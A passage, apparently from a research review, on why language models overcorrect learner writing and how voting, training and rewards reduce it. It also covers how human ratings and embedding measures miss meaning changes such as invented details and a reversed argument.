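A threshold of 4 gives *My brother works in a large store and he throws a party every month*. A threshold of 7 gives *My brother works in a big store and he makes a party every month*. The higher threshold keeps *big* but leaves the error *makes a party* uncorrected. All eight outputs fixed that error, but they used three different verbs, so none got the seven votes needed.

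Voting removes only the changes a model makes inconsistently. The model replaces *shop* every time, so no threshold can keep the word.

That is consistent with the earlier finding that randomness causes little of the overcorrection, because a high threshold does more than remove randomness. An edit that the model gives a 60% probability always appears at temperature zero, but it has only an 11% chance of appearing in at least seven out of eight outputs. For an edit with a 95% probability, that chance is 94%. Voting therefore changes the text mainly where the model gives the new wording a high probability.

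Goto and colleagues also grouped Llama 3.1 8B's edits by how many of the eight outputs contained them. The edits that the model preferred more strongly, meaning those that appeared in more outputs, tended to be correct more often.

On the BEA-2019 test essays, Qwen3-8B's F0.5 score was 56.3 when it always took the most probable token and 68.7 with voting. Per 100 errors, voting reduced unmatched edits from about 52 to 19, but it also reduced good corrections from 63 to 54. A simpler method, choosing the single output that agreed best with the other seven, achieved most of the gain in F0.5, with a score of 66.2. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, choosing one output lowered the score slightly, while voting on separate edits raised it by nine points.

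Some of the improvement comes from removing extraneous text rather than from changes in style. Models sometimes add remarks such as "Okay, this is the corrected sentence" or invent further exercises, and voting removes most of this text because it varies between outputs. Without voting, Llama scored 36.2 on JFLEG, below the 40.5 it would have scored by leaving every sentence uncorrected, so much of its output must have been unusable. Voting raised its score to 58.5.

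Voting helps most with texts that need few corrections. On CWEB-G, a set of website texts with few errors, it raised the F0.5 scores of all three models that had no grammar training by 4 to 14 points, though at most 42% of any model's edits still matched the reference. On German learner texts, which need many more corrections, voting lowered the scores of all three models tested. The method requires no further training, but it needs eight outputs for every sentence.

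### Training a model to leave text alone

Staruch and colleagues found that a model edits less if its training examples include more sentences that need no correction. They then changed the order of the examples. They trained Gemma 2 first on a collection of exam essays, then on the sentences with errors in the BEA-2019 training essays, and finally on the correct sentences from the same essays, which the model had to return unchanged.

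The final stage contains no corrections, so it can only teach the model to copy. The strength of its effect depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of examples shifts the model. The table shows how the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 performed on the development essays at three learning rates for that stage.

| Learning rate in the final stage | Matching edits per 100 errors | Unmatched edits per 100 errors | F0.5 | GLEU on JFLEG |
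|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 58 | 31 | 63.6 | 58.6 |
| 0.0000003 | 50 | 18 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| 0.0000005 | 32 | 9 | 60.9 | 52.9 |

A developer can therefore set how much a model edits almost independently of its grammatical ability. But the setting is hard to get right. The model made over a third fewer good corrections at the third learning rate than at the second, and developers have to find the best rate again for each model and dataset. Staruch and colleagues suspect that their 27-billion-parameter model, which holds the record on BEA-2019, edits slightly too little because they reused the rate they had chosen for the smaller model.

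The training took two to three hours on two or four high-end graphics processors, which is little computing by the standards of language models. But it requires access to the model itself, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

Liang and colleagues (2025) used a different approach, edit-wise preference optimization. Ordinary preference training compares whole responses. Because two corrections of a sentence usually share most of their words, this gives little weight to the few that differ. Their method gives the edited words more weight, so the model learns mainly from the places where one correction is better than the other.

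This training produced the fine-tuned Mistral model that holds the single-model record on CoNLL-2014, and which scored 75.9 on BEA-2019. In Goto and colleagues' tests, voting raised the score of a Llama 2 model trained the same way only from 73.3 to 74.6 on BEA-2019, and did not improve its score on CWEB-G. The training had presumably already removed most of the changes the model made inconsistently.

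### Rewards for small edits

Reinforcement learning lets a model try its own corrections and adjusts it according to how they score. A common method, group relative policy optimization, generates several corrections of the same text and compares each score with the average for the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If four corrections score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first more probable and the last less so. The effect on overcorrection depends on what earns a high score. In *CSRP* (2026), which deals with Chinese text, the reward is highest for corrections that improve the text most per edit, so fixing an error with one change scores higher than fixing it with four. Li and Wan (2026), in *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, trained a separate model to score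 the corrections, giving extra weight to edited words as Liang and colleagues did. Scoring with this model worked better than scoring by fixed rules.

Another Chinese system, CEC-Zero, needs no human corrections. *VAA-CSEC* (2026) describes its reward as based on agreement among the model's own candidate corrections. This should have the same weakness as voting, perhaps more severely, because training would reinforce any unnecessary change the model already makes consistently.

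The most detailed English experiment concerns a different kind of editing. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to make online arguments more appropriate, for example by removing insults. The model returns a list of separate edits instead of a new text. Three programs, set up with the help of a large collection of human revisions, check whether each edit:

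- stays close enough in meaning to the original sentence;
- leaves the sentence at least as fluent as before;
- follows a pattern of kept, added, deleted and replaced words that is typical of human editors.

An edit counts as human-like if it passes all three checks. The reward combines the share of human-like edits with the appropriateness of the argument after those edits.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Human-like edits | Similarity of the new text to the original (BERTScore) | Arguments that became appropriate |
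|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard model | 54% | 0.71 | 40% |
| Reward for appropriateness alone | 32% | 0.33 | 90% |
| Reward for appropriateness and human-like edits | 67% | 0.74 | 42% |

Rewarding only the result made the model rewrite far more heavily, even though that reward didn't require large changes. This is further indirect evidence that preference training can teach chatbots to overcorrect, though removing insults requires larger changes than fixing verb endings.

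The rise in human-like edits from 54% to 67% is less impressive than it looks, because the programs that measured it also provided the reward during training. Human raters saw little difference. They rated the edits 4.42 out of 5 for human-likeness before the training and 4.46 after it, and only the gain in fluency was statistically significant.

Ziegenbein and colleagues also ran the trained model on its own output until it had revised each argument 11 times. Individual edits stayed almost as close in meaning to the sentences they changed as they had been at first, but the argument as a whole drifted well away from the original. Raters still ranked the eleventh version best in 82% of cases and the first version best in 9%. Limiting the size of each edit therefore doesn't preserve a text's meaning if the edits accumulate, and people who judge the text by its overall quality may prefer the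 version that has drifted.

### Showing each change separately

A tool can also leave the model as it is and let the writer decide on each change. Google (2025) offered web developers a trial of a proofreading function built into its Chrome browser. According to its documentation, *Proofreader API*, the function returns a fully corrected text and a list of corrections, each with its position in the original. A website can use these positions to highlight each error and leave the rest of the text as it was.

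Chrome has a separate function for rewriting, which *Write and Rewrite with built-in AI* (Wasserman, 2025) describes as a way to adjust a draft's tone, length and focus. Offering two functions makes the writer's request less ambiguous, but the functions overlap, since Google's announcement says that the proofreader provides "grammar and style corrections". According to the documentation, the planned options to label each correction by type and to explain it don't work yet, so a website can't simply hide the stylistic ones. *Intent to Experiment* also warns that results will vary between browsers, and over time, as the underlying models and prompts change.

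Suggested edits can be offered separately only if each makes sense on its own. Ziegenbein and colleagues observe that comparing a model's rewrite with the original often yields scattered changes that depend on one another. For example, when a model changes *Because the company that need worker will ask* to *Companies looking to hire often require*, a writer can accept the new opening, keep *will ask*, and get a correct sentence, but accepting only *often require* produces *Because the company that need worker often require*.

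The writer also has to read every suggestion. For every 100 errors, Gemini 3.1-Pro would present about 139 suggestions with the plain request and about 80 with the optimized prompt. A shorter list is easier to check carefully, but no published test seems to have measured whether writers catch unwanted changes in either list.

Some writers forbid ordinary chatbots to change their text and ask for separate suggestions instead. The blog post *LLM proofreading update* describes asking ChatGPT and Claude to list errors by line number, make no changes and offer no advice on style. Both found real mistakes, mostly missing words and inconsistent tenses, along with a tolerable number of imaginary ones. The two main difficulties were stopping the advice on style and getting correct line numbers. The blogger solved the second by numbering the lines before pasting in the text. Because the blogger makes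 every correction by hand, an unnecessary suggestion wastes a little time but can't change the post unnoticed.

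## How readers rate the corrected sentences

Scores based on reference corrections can't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a damaging one, so several research groups asked people to rate the corrected sentences. The most detailed ratings are from 2023 and cover models that newer ones have since replaced, but they still show how easily people mix up their liking for smooth sentences with their judgment of meaning.

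### One score for fluency and meaning

In *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction*, Coyne and colleagues took 100 sentences from the BEA-2019 development essays and 100 from JFLEG. Crowdworkers scored five versions of each sentence from 0 to 10, based on whether it kept the original meaning and sounded fluent and natural. Three people scored each set, and a statistical method turned their scores into ratings between 0 and 1.

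| Version of the sentence | Rating on BEA-2019 | F0.5 on BEA-2019 | Rating on JFLEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's original | 0.449 | 0 | 0.465 |
| Specialized system (a different one for each test set) | 0.568 | 39.1 | 0.662 |
| Human reference | 0.706 | 84.0 | 0.712 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.769 | 37.9 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4 | 0.788 | 38.0 | 0.809 |

Raters preferred both GPT models' corrections to the human reference, even though the models had slightly lower F0.5 scores than the specialized system. Incomplete references explain part of the disagreement between the ratings and the F0.5 scores. But the ratings are also biased, because each person gave a single number for meaning and fluency together, so a large gain in fluency could hide a loss of meaning.

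One learner wrote about being reminded of *a trip that I have recently been to and the place is Agra*. The human editor changed the end to *been on and the place I visited was Agra*, and raters gave the corrected sentence 3.7 out of 10. GPT-4 wrote *This reminds me of a recent trip I took to Agra*, which scored 10. The raters' preference is reasonable, because GPT-4's version keeps all the information and is much better English. Still, 3.7 is very low for a faithful correction whose main fault is clumsiness.

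The average ratings also make the models' lead look more consistent than it was. Coyne and colleagues counted the sentences in which the scores differed by more than two points. Of these, both GPT models outscored the human reference in 14 sentences on BEA-2019, and the reference outscored the models in 13. On JFLEG, the counts were 24 and 10.

Fang and colleagues had three postgraduate students rate the fluency of corrections to 150 CoNLL-2014 sentences. Their definition of fluency included preserving the intended meaning, so the scores don't measure changes of meaning separately. The students rated ChatGPT the most fluent of four systems, and it also overcorrected the most. In general, the less a system kept to minimal edits, the more fluent the students found it.

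SOME, an automatic score from 2020, combines separate measures of grammar, fluency and meaning. Its developers adjusted the weights to match human judgments as closely as possible, and the best match gave fluency 98% of the weight. In *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction*, Östling, Gillholm and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the correction systems of the time, which edited so cautiously that human judges saw few sentences that read well but had changed their meaning. SOME gives a high score to *He He He He He* as a correction of *He is going school*.

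More careful judges also liked rewrites. For *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, three native speakers ranked 15 versions of CoNLL-2014 sentences after reading the text around them. They ranked the experts' fluency edits collected by Sakaguchi and colleagues first, GPT-3.5's corrections second, and experts' minimal edits fifth. Coyne and colleagues compared the models only with minimal edits and with JFLEG's rather conservative references, so their results don't show that GPT-4 could beat a skilled editor who was free to rewrite.

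### Guesses that scored well

Readers can reward a model for inventing something the writer didn't say. One learner in the BEA-2019 essays wrote that driving is more convenient *because you carry on more things in your own car than travelling by car*. The comparison makes no sense because both halves are about cars. Readers gave a 4 to the human editor's version, which corrected the grammar but kept *travelling by car*, and a 9 to GPT-4's, which changed the phrase to *traveling by public transportation*.

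Coyne and colleagues think the learner probably meant public transportation, and that is the most natural reading. But *your own car* could also suggest a contrast with a taxi or a friend's car. The 9 shows that raters found the guess convincing, but the guess could still be wrong.

The exact score is also unreliable, because scores for single sentences are very noisy. GPT-3.5 made the same guess and produced the same sentence, except for the British *travelling* and *public transport*, and it scored 7.7. The specialized system kept the senseless comparison and the mistaken *carry on*, and still scored 6.7, well above the human editor's better version. Agreement between raters on the BEA-2019 sentences was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

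The second example is harder to defend as a correction. The learner wrote *If the film doesn't arrive on time, it immediately*, leaving out the main verb.

| Version | Second half of the sentence | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's original | *it immediately* | 1.3 |
| Human reference | *it immediately* | 1.3 |
| Specialized system | *it will immediately* | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | *it will be shown immediately* | 4.0 |
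| GPT-3.5 | *it will be cancelled immediately* | 9.7 |

The two models' corrections gave opposite accounts of what happened to the film, so at least one was wrong, and possibly both. If the film was a DVD from an online shop, for example, the learner may have wanted it replaced. Raters could only judge which ending sounded more likely, and they strongly preferred *cancelled*. The human editor's correction, which added no invented details, got the same score as the uncorrected sentence.

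Human editors also guess at what a learner meant, and raters sometimes prefer their versions to the models'. Another learner wrote *By the time up everyone should be gathered up in a certain place*. The human reference began *When the time is up* and scored 9.3. GPT-4 left *By the time up* unchanged and scored 3.3, while the specialized system guessed *By the time everyone gets up*. Raters again had to choose between readings without knowing what the learner meant.

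### Separate ratings for meaning

Östling and colleagues rated grammar, fluency and meaning separately instead of using the combined score. They used 192 sentences by learners of Swedish, 64 from each of three broad proficiency levels. Three automatic systems, including the 2022 version of GPT-3, corrected the sentences. Two native speakers also rewrote them, one staying close to the learner's wording and the other changing as much as necessary to make them sound idiomatic. After a two-person pilot, one annotator rated everything from 1 to 4.

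| Version | Grammar | Fluency | Meaning | Sentences with a moderate or substantial change of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granska, a rule-based checker | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 24 |
| Neural translation system | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 32 |
| GPT-3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 28 |
| Human, close to the original | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Human, free rewrite | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5 |

GPT-3 came close to the human editors on grammar and fluency but did no better than the older systems at preserving meaning. It changed the meaning at least moderately in about 15% of the sentences, compared with 2–3% for the human editors. The gap was widest at the middle level of proficiency, where the sentences had the most errors and GPT-3 averaged 3.1 for meaning.

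The comparison favored the human editors, however. Both worked from an existing minimal correction by someone who had read the learner's whole text and had already settled the difficult readings, while GPT-3 was given one raw sentence at a time. The annotator also judged meaning against that correction. Östling and colleagues checked GPT-3's 28 bad cases and found that 8 needed wider context. Excluding those 8, GPT-3 still changed the meaning of about 10% of the sentences.

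An editor who knew what the learner meant could reword sentences freely and still lose very little of their meaning. Granska, which can only apply its rules, altered the meaning almost as often as GPT-3. So the amount of rewriting may matter less than whether the editor has understood the sentence, although rewriting gives an editor who has misunderstood it more ways to change the meaning.

In *Evaluating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Grammatical Error Correction for Brazilian Portuguese*, Penteado and Perez (2023) found that GPT-4 did clearly better than GPT-3.5. They told both models to fix the grammar in 484 sentences, 202 of them already correct, without changing the meaning. They then sorted the unwanted results by hand.

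| Result | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded change, same meaning | 54 | 6 |
| Grammatical sentence, changed meaning | 41 | 13 |
| Error left uncorrected | 22 | 23 |
| Change that made the sentence ungrammatical | 3 | 1 |

By this count, GPT-3.5 changed the meaning of 8.5% of the sentences, and GPT-4 changed the meaning of 2.7%. Penteado and Perez's examples suggest that many of these changes were slight. In one, GPT-3.5 replaced *encheu o balde de água* with *encheu o balde com água*, though both would normally mean that a man filled a bucket with water. In another, it moved a phrase about Mercury being in retrograde. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the two models than for counting serious changes in meaning.

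These ratings have one advantage over the others. Native speakers wrote each faulty sentence together with its correct version, so the intended meaning was known. But a native speaker's sentence with a planted error is usually much easier to understand than a sentence by a struggling learner.

### Ratings of newer models

Recent studies with human judges tend to rate meaning together with something else, which makes models from 2025 and 2026 hard to compare on meaning alone. In *Introducing OmniGEC* (2025), 15 native speakers of Ukrainian graded corrections from 1 to 5. The lowest grade covered corrections that changed the meaning, introduced new errors or switched to another language. Machine-made corrections averaged about 3.5 to 3.7, but these averages don't show how many corrections changed the meaning.

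In *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts in teaching, proofreading or linguistics judged individual edits with the neighboring sentences in view. An edit was valid only if it was grammatical, kept or clarified the meaning, and made the sentence more fluent. The experts rejected about two thirds of the 1,962 edits they judged. They could reject an edit for distorting the meaning, but also for being a faithful synonym that added nothing.

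In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) tested grammar by having trained raters check whether recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models found and repaired 39 errors. Labib and colleagues do report a score for "meaning retention", but a program calculates it by comparing the model's edits with the reference.

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) come closest to a separate rating in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*. They argue that fluency alone isn't evidence of a good correction, and they trained a program to score faithfulness separately from grammar and fluency. But three language models judged its training examples, and they have no better access to the writer's intentions than crowdworkers do.

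GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, so newer models plausibly misread fewer sentences, but they can still invent things. *Accurate but Natural?* (Woollaston, Flanagan and Ogata, 2026) gives an example from a Japanese student aged between 14 and 16, who wrote about breaking their glasses: *I god scolded by my mom. I reflected. but I broke it again.* Gemma 4, an open model from Google, kept *I reflected* when told to fix only mechanical errors, but changed it to *I promised her I'd be more careful* when told to write natural English that preserved the core meaning.

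The student may have been translating the Japanese *hansei*, which means looking back on a mistake with regret and resolving to do better. If so, the model's correction conveyed the right feeling, but it also added a promise to the mother that the student never mentioned. The promise is believable, so a rater who saw only the two texts could easily accept it.

Woollaston and colleagues checked whether meaning was preserved by comparing embeddings. They also inspected every text with a similarity below 0.5, found only invalid input such as keyboard spam, and concluded that the students' meaning had remained intact throughout. That conclusion is too strong. The rewrite with the invented promise had a similarity of 0.904 to the student's text, higher than roughly three quarters of the 3,830 rewrites in the study, so they would not have found it by inspecting only the least similar texts.

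### Why a rater can't check what the writer meant

A rater first works out what the faulty sentence means, then compares the correction with that interpretation. If the rater and the model make the same guess, the correction looks faithful even if the guess is wrong. Raters are therefore much better at catching unlikely guesses, such as the guess that a late film *will be shown immediately*, than likely ones. As models get better at making likely guesses, raters will catch fewer of the models' mistakes.

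Reading the surrounding text helps readers judge a correction. In one CoNLL-2014 essay, a student wrote that a disease is hereditary and then asked, *Do one who suffered from this disease keep it a secret of infrom their relatives?* One system returned *Should someone who suffered from this disease keep it a secret or inform their relatives?* Another returned *Does someone who suffers from this disease keep it a secret from their relatives?* The second version is good English but drops the choice between secrecy and telling the family. The student wrote next that having regular health checks is *also* a duty, which supports the first system's reading.

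When the judges in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* assessed these corrections edit by edit, the two tied for first place. When they ranked whole sentences in context, the first stayed at the top and the second came last. The paper attributes the drop to a possible lack of fluency and naturalness in context, but the lost choice seems at least as good an explanation.

When context can't settle a question, researchers can ask the writer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, though they studied whole paragraphs, not error correction. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. A language model then wrote a version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating of the proposal, and the writers edited it until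 it reflected their opinion.

Writers changed the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. Yet separate readers rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers said they would not want to seem more extreme.

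The writers may have failed to notice a distortion, but Röttger and colleagues measured distortion against the impression that readers got from the writer's own paragraph. Someone who writes weakly may hold a stronger view than that paragraph conveys, so the model's version could be closer to what the writer thinks. Either way, a writer's approval of a finished paragraph is a rather unreliable check on its meaning, because it is easier to approve of a text in general than to examine each claim.

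Non-native speakers interviewed for *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers* (2023) often couldn't tell which of several suggested paraphrases was best. Six said they didn't know the tone or nuance of the suggestions, and one was often unsure whether a grammatical suggestion was polite. Better tools may reduce the problem. In *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases* (2024), Kim, Le and colleagues gave 22 non-native writers a paraphrasing tool with five kinds of supporting information. The writers used that information to compare suggestions, although they also relied heavily on the paraphrases.

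### Guessing or asking

There are good reasons to let a model guess. Some sentences can't be corrected without interpreting them, and if they are left alone, nobody can follow the text. The most likely reading is often right, as it probably was with public transportation. Human proofreaders often guess too, and a writer who sees a wrong guess can reject it.

If a model guesses a missing word wrongly, the writer has to notice the mistake. Anyone can see that *it immediately* lacks a verb, and a teacher or friend could ask what should go there. Once a model has changed it to *it will be cancelled immediately*, later readers have no reason to ask. A wrong guess in good English can therefore do more harm than the original error, particularly in a complaint, a medical history or a witness statement.

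Coyne and colleagues suggest that a tool could highlight such a sentence as ungrammatical or comment that a verb is missing. Human proofreaders do something similar; the lightest editor in Harwood's study, for example, mostly left queries and comments. Asking writers about a sentence may also teach them more than correcting it. Language models usually give the answer immediately, but Šekrst and Kovačić draw on classroom research in which learners engaged most with feedback when the teacher helped them repair a sentence without giving the answer right away.

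Models may not ask for clarification unless encouraged to. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests programming assistants on ambiguous instructions, reports that when they have only one turn, their most common failure is to adopt a likely meaning without saying so. Another failure is to ask something too vague to help, such as whether the user can provide more details. Programming is a different task, but a proofreading tool that returns one finished text also has no opportunity to ask before it answers.

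A useful question names the possible meanings. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) prompts a model with examples of such questions. For *Jon will wash his car, and Mary will too*, the question is whether they will wash the same car or different ones. A model could similarly ask the learner with the late film whether it will be cancelled, shown or something else. A second-language writer can probably answer that more easily than a question about whether a paraphrase has the right tone, because it concerns what happened and not how the English sounds.

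A tool could ask writers what they meant without becoming tiresome, because few sentences seem to need a question. The Ukrainian graders could reject a sentence if they couldn't understand it or judge its correction, and they rejected under 3% of those with machine-made corrections. In the Swedish study, GPT-3 wrongly corrected 8 sentences that needed more context, about 4% of the total. Neither figure measures exactly how often a tool should ask, and beginners' texts would need more questions. At 4%, a 20-sentence essay would raise about one question. The tool could correct the other sentences as usual and leave that one for the writer to explain.

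## Whether whole texts keep their argument and tone

An argument depends on what each sentence means, but also on how certain the writer sounds and how much she concedes to the other side. An editor can change the writer's certainty or concessions without producing a sentence that looks wrong, so ratings of single sentences tend to miss these changes. Several studies have compared whole essays and posts before and after a model edited them, but in most of them the researchers asked the model to do more than proofread.

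### Student essays about self-driving cars

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, by Abdulhai, White and colleagues, has the most detailed comparison. It uses 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, arguing for or against self-driving cars in the style of a newspaper opinion piece. Each student revised the essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and a small Claude model, with five instructions, and compared the results with the students' own second drafts.

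The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which represent each essay as hundreds of numbers. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the essays varied most, and plotted each essay as a point on a plane. An arrow from the first draft to the second shows how far and in which direction the revision moved the essay. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way.

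For vocabulary, they used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word appears in two texts. If P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of word w in the two drafts, and M(w) is the average of those shares, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/M(w))

The result is 0 if both drafts use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no words in common. If a reviser replaces a tenth of the words, and neither the old words nor the new ones appear elsewhere in the essay, the divergence is 0.1. The paper's plots label the values as distances, which often means the square root of the divergence. A value of 0.25 would then mean that the reviser replaced less than a tenth of the words, rather than a quarter. The revisions rank in the same order either way.

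When asked for what Abdulhai and colleagues call minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, whereas the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The researchers conclude that language models alter a text's meaning even when users ask for minimal edits.

### What the models were asked to do

The main text of the paper describes the minimal instruction as a request for "only necessary corrections", but the wording in the appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." That is a request for a complete rewrite, so the figures for adjectives and pronouns don't measure the effect of minimal edits. Of the five instructions, only "Revise this essay for grammar" resembles a request to proofread.

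In the main runs, the models also received the expert's comments on the draft, which dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A request for better evidence conflicts with an instruction to revise for grammar, so it is not surprising if a model given both changes the content. The runs without comments, reported in the appendix, are a much fairer test of proofreading.

| Who revised the essay | Instruction | Expert's comments supplied? | Change in the mix of words |
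|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Revise the draft | Yes | About 0.2–0.3 |
| Models | Revise for grammar | No | 0.19–0.28 |
| Models | Revise for grammar | Yes | 0.32–0.48 |
| Models | Rewrite at a similar length | No | About 0.6 |
| Models | Rewrite at a similar length | Yes | 0.57–0.62 |

With only the grammar instruction, the models changed the mix of words about as much as the students did. Adding the comments increased the change by about half for Gemini and by about 70% for the other two models. The rewrite instruction changed the vocabulary far more, with or without comments. For the Claude model, it even had more effect than a general request to revise the essay, which scored 0.48.

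The gap between the instructions is even larger in the embeddings. Without comments, gpt-5-mini moved the essays by 0.051 on the plot when it revised for grammar and by 0.240 when it rewrote them. For Gemini, the figures were 0.039 and 0.347. The changes in parts of speech also shrank in the grammar runs, where the largest falls without comments appear to have been around 10%.

These results are much less alarming than the paper's summary, but they don't show that the models proofread well. The students were responding to an expert's comments, and some added whole paragraphs. Someone correcting only the grammar should have changed far fewer words than the students did. The study has no grammar-only corrections to compare with the models' edits, so it can't show how much of the 0.19–0.28 was unnecessary.

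A separate trial in the same paper had people write essays rather than proofread them. Those who relied heavily on a chatbot to generate their essay were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than people who had no chatbot.

### A grammar edit that reversed an argument

Averages can hide serious mistakes, and the paper includes one that the Claude model made when instructed to correct grammar. The student's essay ended with a cautious judgment against self-driving cars.

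| | Reason | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Student | *the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons* | *perhaps America is not ready* |
| Model | *the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits* | *America is not ready [...] until we can implement them efficiently* |

The student's sentence has no grammatical error to correct. The model seems to have replaced *perks* and *cons* with more formal synonyms and put them in the wrong order. The student wrote that the advantages were too small, and the edit changed this to the disadvantages. Small disadvantages are a reason to adopt the cars, but the model kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, so the argument no longer makes sense.

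The model made other changes that are easier to miss. It removed *perhaps*, which turned a tentative judgment into a firm one. It added *until we can implement them efficiently*, which suggests that the obstacles are practical and temporary, although the student had said only that the cars were unsuitable "at this time". In the essay's previous sentence, it also added that the tension caused by the transition would last until production costs fell. The comments or another part of the essay may have suggested that addition, but it is hard to imagine a comment that asked for the reversal.

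Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed a student's conclusion even when told to make minimal or grammar edits. They give examples but no count, and the examples show that this can happen but not how often it does.

### Smaller changes in certainty

The appendix contains three complete essays with gpt-5-mini's grammar edits. All three argue for the same position after editing, but the model changed how strongly the students made their claims, as these extracts show.

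| Student's draft | gpt-5-mini's grammar edit | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars *will be more of a hindrance to society than a help* | *are likely to be more of a hindrance than a help in the near term* | Less certain and limited in time |
| Tests are *proving that the hassle creates more danger* | *those trials suggest the hassle may create more danger* | Less certain |
| *they would be electric* | *if self-driving cars are electric* | Turned into a condition |
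| *traffic incidents could eventually cease* | *could substantially reduce the number and severity of crashes* | A smaller benefit |
| *I believe this would be an accommodation* | *This accommodation would make many destinations more accessible* | More certain |

None of these changes corrects grammar, though several are sensible advice. Tests in a few places can't prove that the cars are more dangerous, and crashes are unlikely to disappear altogether. But a teacher who reads the edited essay would misjudge how carefully the student reasons. All five original claims remain in the students' own second drafts, so the students apparently saw no need to change them even after reading the expert's comments.

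The model weakened claims on both sides of the debate. The first two extracts come from an opponent of self-driving cars and the fourth from a supporter. The model also ended the opponent's essay by recommending that *cautious, well-regulated testing* continue, which the student never suggested. The paper argues that the models push essays toward support for the technology. These examples look more like a push toward moderation, but three essays the researchers chose as illustrations can't establish either pattern.

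At least some of the new material in these edits probably came from the expert's comments. Both the opponent's own second draft and the model's grammar edit add an explanation of what a hacker could do to a car. The supporter's second draft adds a paragraph on people's objections to the cars, and the grammar edit expands on the same subject. These parallels suggest that the expert asked for this material and that the comments were in the model's input. The changes in certainty are harder to attribute to the comments, since the students didn't make those changes.

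Broader instructions led gpt-5-mini to invent facts and feelings. One student described a car accident involving her roommate's friends on a slippery road. When asked for a general revision, the model made the road icy and stated that *impaired driving judgment* had helped cause the crash, though the student had mentioned alcohol only as one of the things that can affect drivers in general. When asked to rewrite the text at a similar length, it added *That accident has haunted me*. Such inventions are not to be expected when a model only corrects grammar, but they are a risk when a writer asks for an "improved" version of a personal story.

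### Style and meaning in the same measurement

An embedding represents everything that helps a model tell texts apart, including topic, tone and formality. If a model makes 86 essays more formal, their embeddings may all move in the same direction even if their arguments stay the same. The axes of the plots have no fixed meaning, so the plots can't show whether a shared movement comes from a change in formality or a change of opinion.

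In her first draft, the student who wrote about the accident weighs up both sides and concludes that she wouldn't buy a self-driving car. In her second, she argues that society should not adopt self-driving cars, and adds that they would destroy jobs and make people less attentive. This changes the argument much more than gpt-5-mini's grammar edit did. Yet the students' revisions as a group moved only slightly on the plots. If many students changed their arguments this much, the measure mostly failed to detect it, perhaps because they kept their own style and most of their sentences.

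The choice of axes may also make the models' changes easier to see than the students'. Principal component analysis picks the directions in which the texts vary most, and large, similar changes by the models create a lot of variation in one direction. If the analysis included the models' versions, the plots would show their changes clearly and hide many of the students'.

A simpler weakness of word counts is that they can miss a reversed argument. Changing *the perks do not outweigh the cons* to *the cons do not outweigh the perks* gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of zero, since both sentences contain the same words. Adding or removing one *not* in a 500-word essay would give a divergence close to zero.

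In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* (2024), researchers removed almost all traces of sentiment from the embeddings of Amazon reviews while keeping traces of other information. This supports the concern that a text's embedding might lose information about the writer's attitude and still resemble the original in most other ways.

These limits help to explain an apparent contradiction. Sourati and colleagues concluded that rewriting kept the core content of texts, since most rewrites had an embedding similarity above 0.95. Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings too, but reported large changes of meaning. The two results may describe changes of much the same size. For embeddings of length 1, the usual format, similarity s and distance d are related by

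d = √(2(1 − s))

A similarity of 0.95 is therefore a distance of 0.32. On Abdulhai and colleagues' plots, the shifts for the rewriting instruction were between 0.23 and 0.35. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because embedding models differ in how far apart they place texts and a two-dimensional plot leaves out some of the movement. But the same edit could easily count as "core content retained" in one study and a "large semantic shift" in the other. Neither study calibrated its measure on edits known to preserve or reverse an argument.

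### Opinions in edited social media posts

A second group, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), tried to measure opinion separately. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, they asked nine language models to edit Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

None of their prompts asked for proofreading. A standing instruction told each model to make posts clear and concise, keep them to two or three sentences, and preserve the user's voice and meaning. The request itself then took one of three forms:

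- "Improve the following post";
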